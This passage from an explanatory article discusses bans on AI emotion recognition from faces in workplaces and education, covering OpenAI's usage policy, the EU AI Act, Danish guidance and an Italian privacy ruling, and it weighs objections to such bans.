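Policies for general AI models now matter more, because anyone can ask one to label the emotion on a face. OpenAI's October 2025 usage policies forbid customers from inferring people's emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons. This largely repeats the European ban but applies to customers worldwide. Enforcement depends on OpenAI noticing violations, which is difficult when an employer's request looks like any other question about a picture.

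### Are the bans a mistake?

The most practical objection to bans is that they prevent helpful uses. In the EU, an employer could not use facial analysis to identify burnout early and reduce people's workloads. Researchers have yet to show that software can recognise burnout from a face, but the ban would have a greater downside if they developed a reliable method. The Commission has said it will regularly review its guidelines, but it can't use them to add a wellbeing exception to the Act.

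Better software would weaken part of the case for a ban. Digitaliseringsstyrelsen begins its guidance with the technology's unreliability, explaining that a smile does not always mean happiness. Lawmakers could address that problem by setting an accuracy standard and requiring independent tests. But the AI Act also cites intrusion into people's privacy and employers' power over workers. Greater accuracy would make the intrusion worse, because an employee who is angry about a new policy may have good reason to hide that anger from a manager.

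Human managers also misread faces, and no law forbids them to guess how employees feel, so a ban on software leaves their bias in place. This is another objection to a ban, and it would be a strong one if vendors had shown that their products judge workers more fairly than managers do. Until they do, employers have safer ways to reduce the bias, such as standard interview questions.

Some critics may object that adults should be free to use these tools. The Italian decision suggests a workable compromise. The Garante objected to sending employers the results from Myndoor's plug-in, even as an average, but not to employees using the plug-in for themselves. A similar rule for facial analysis would let Ben check how he comes across in meetings without giving his manager a score.
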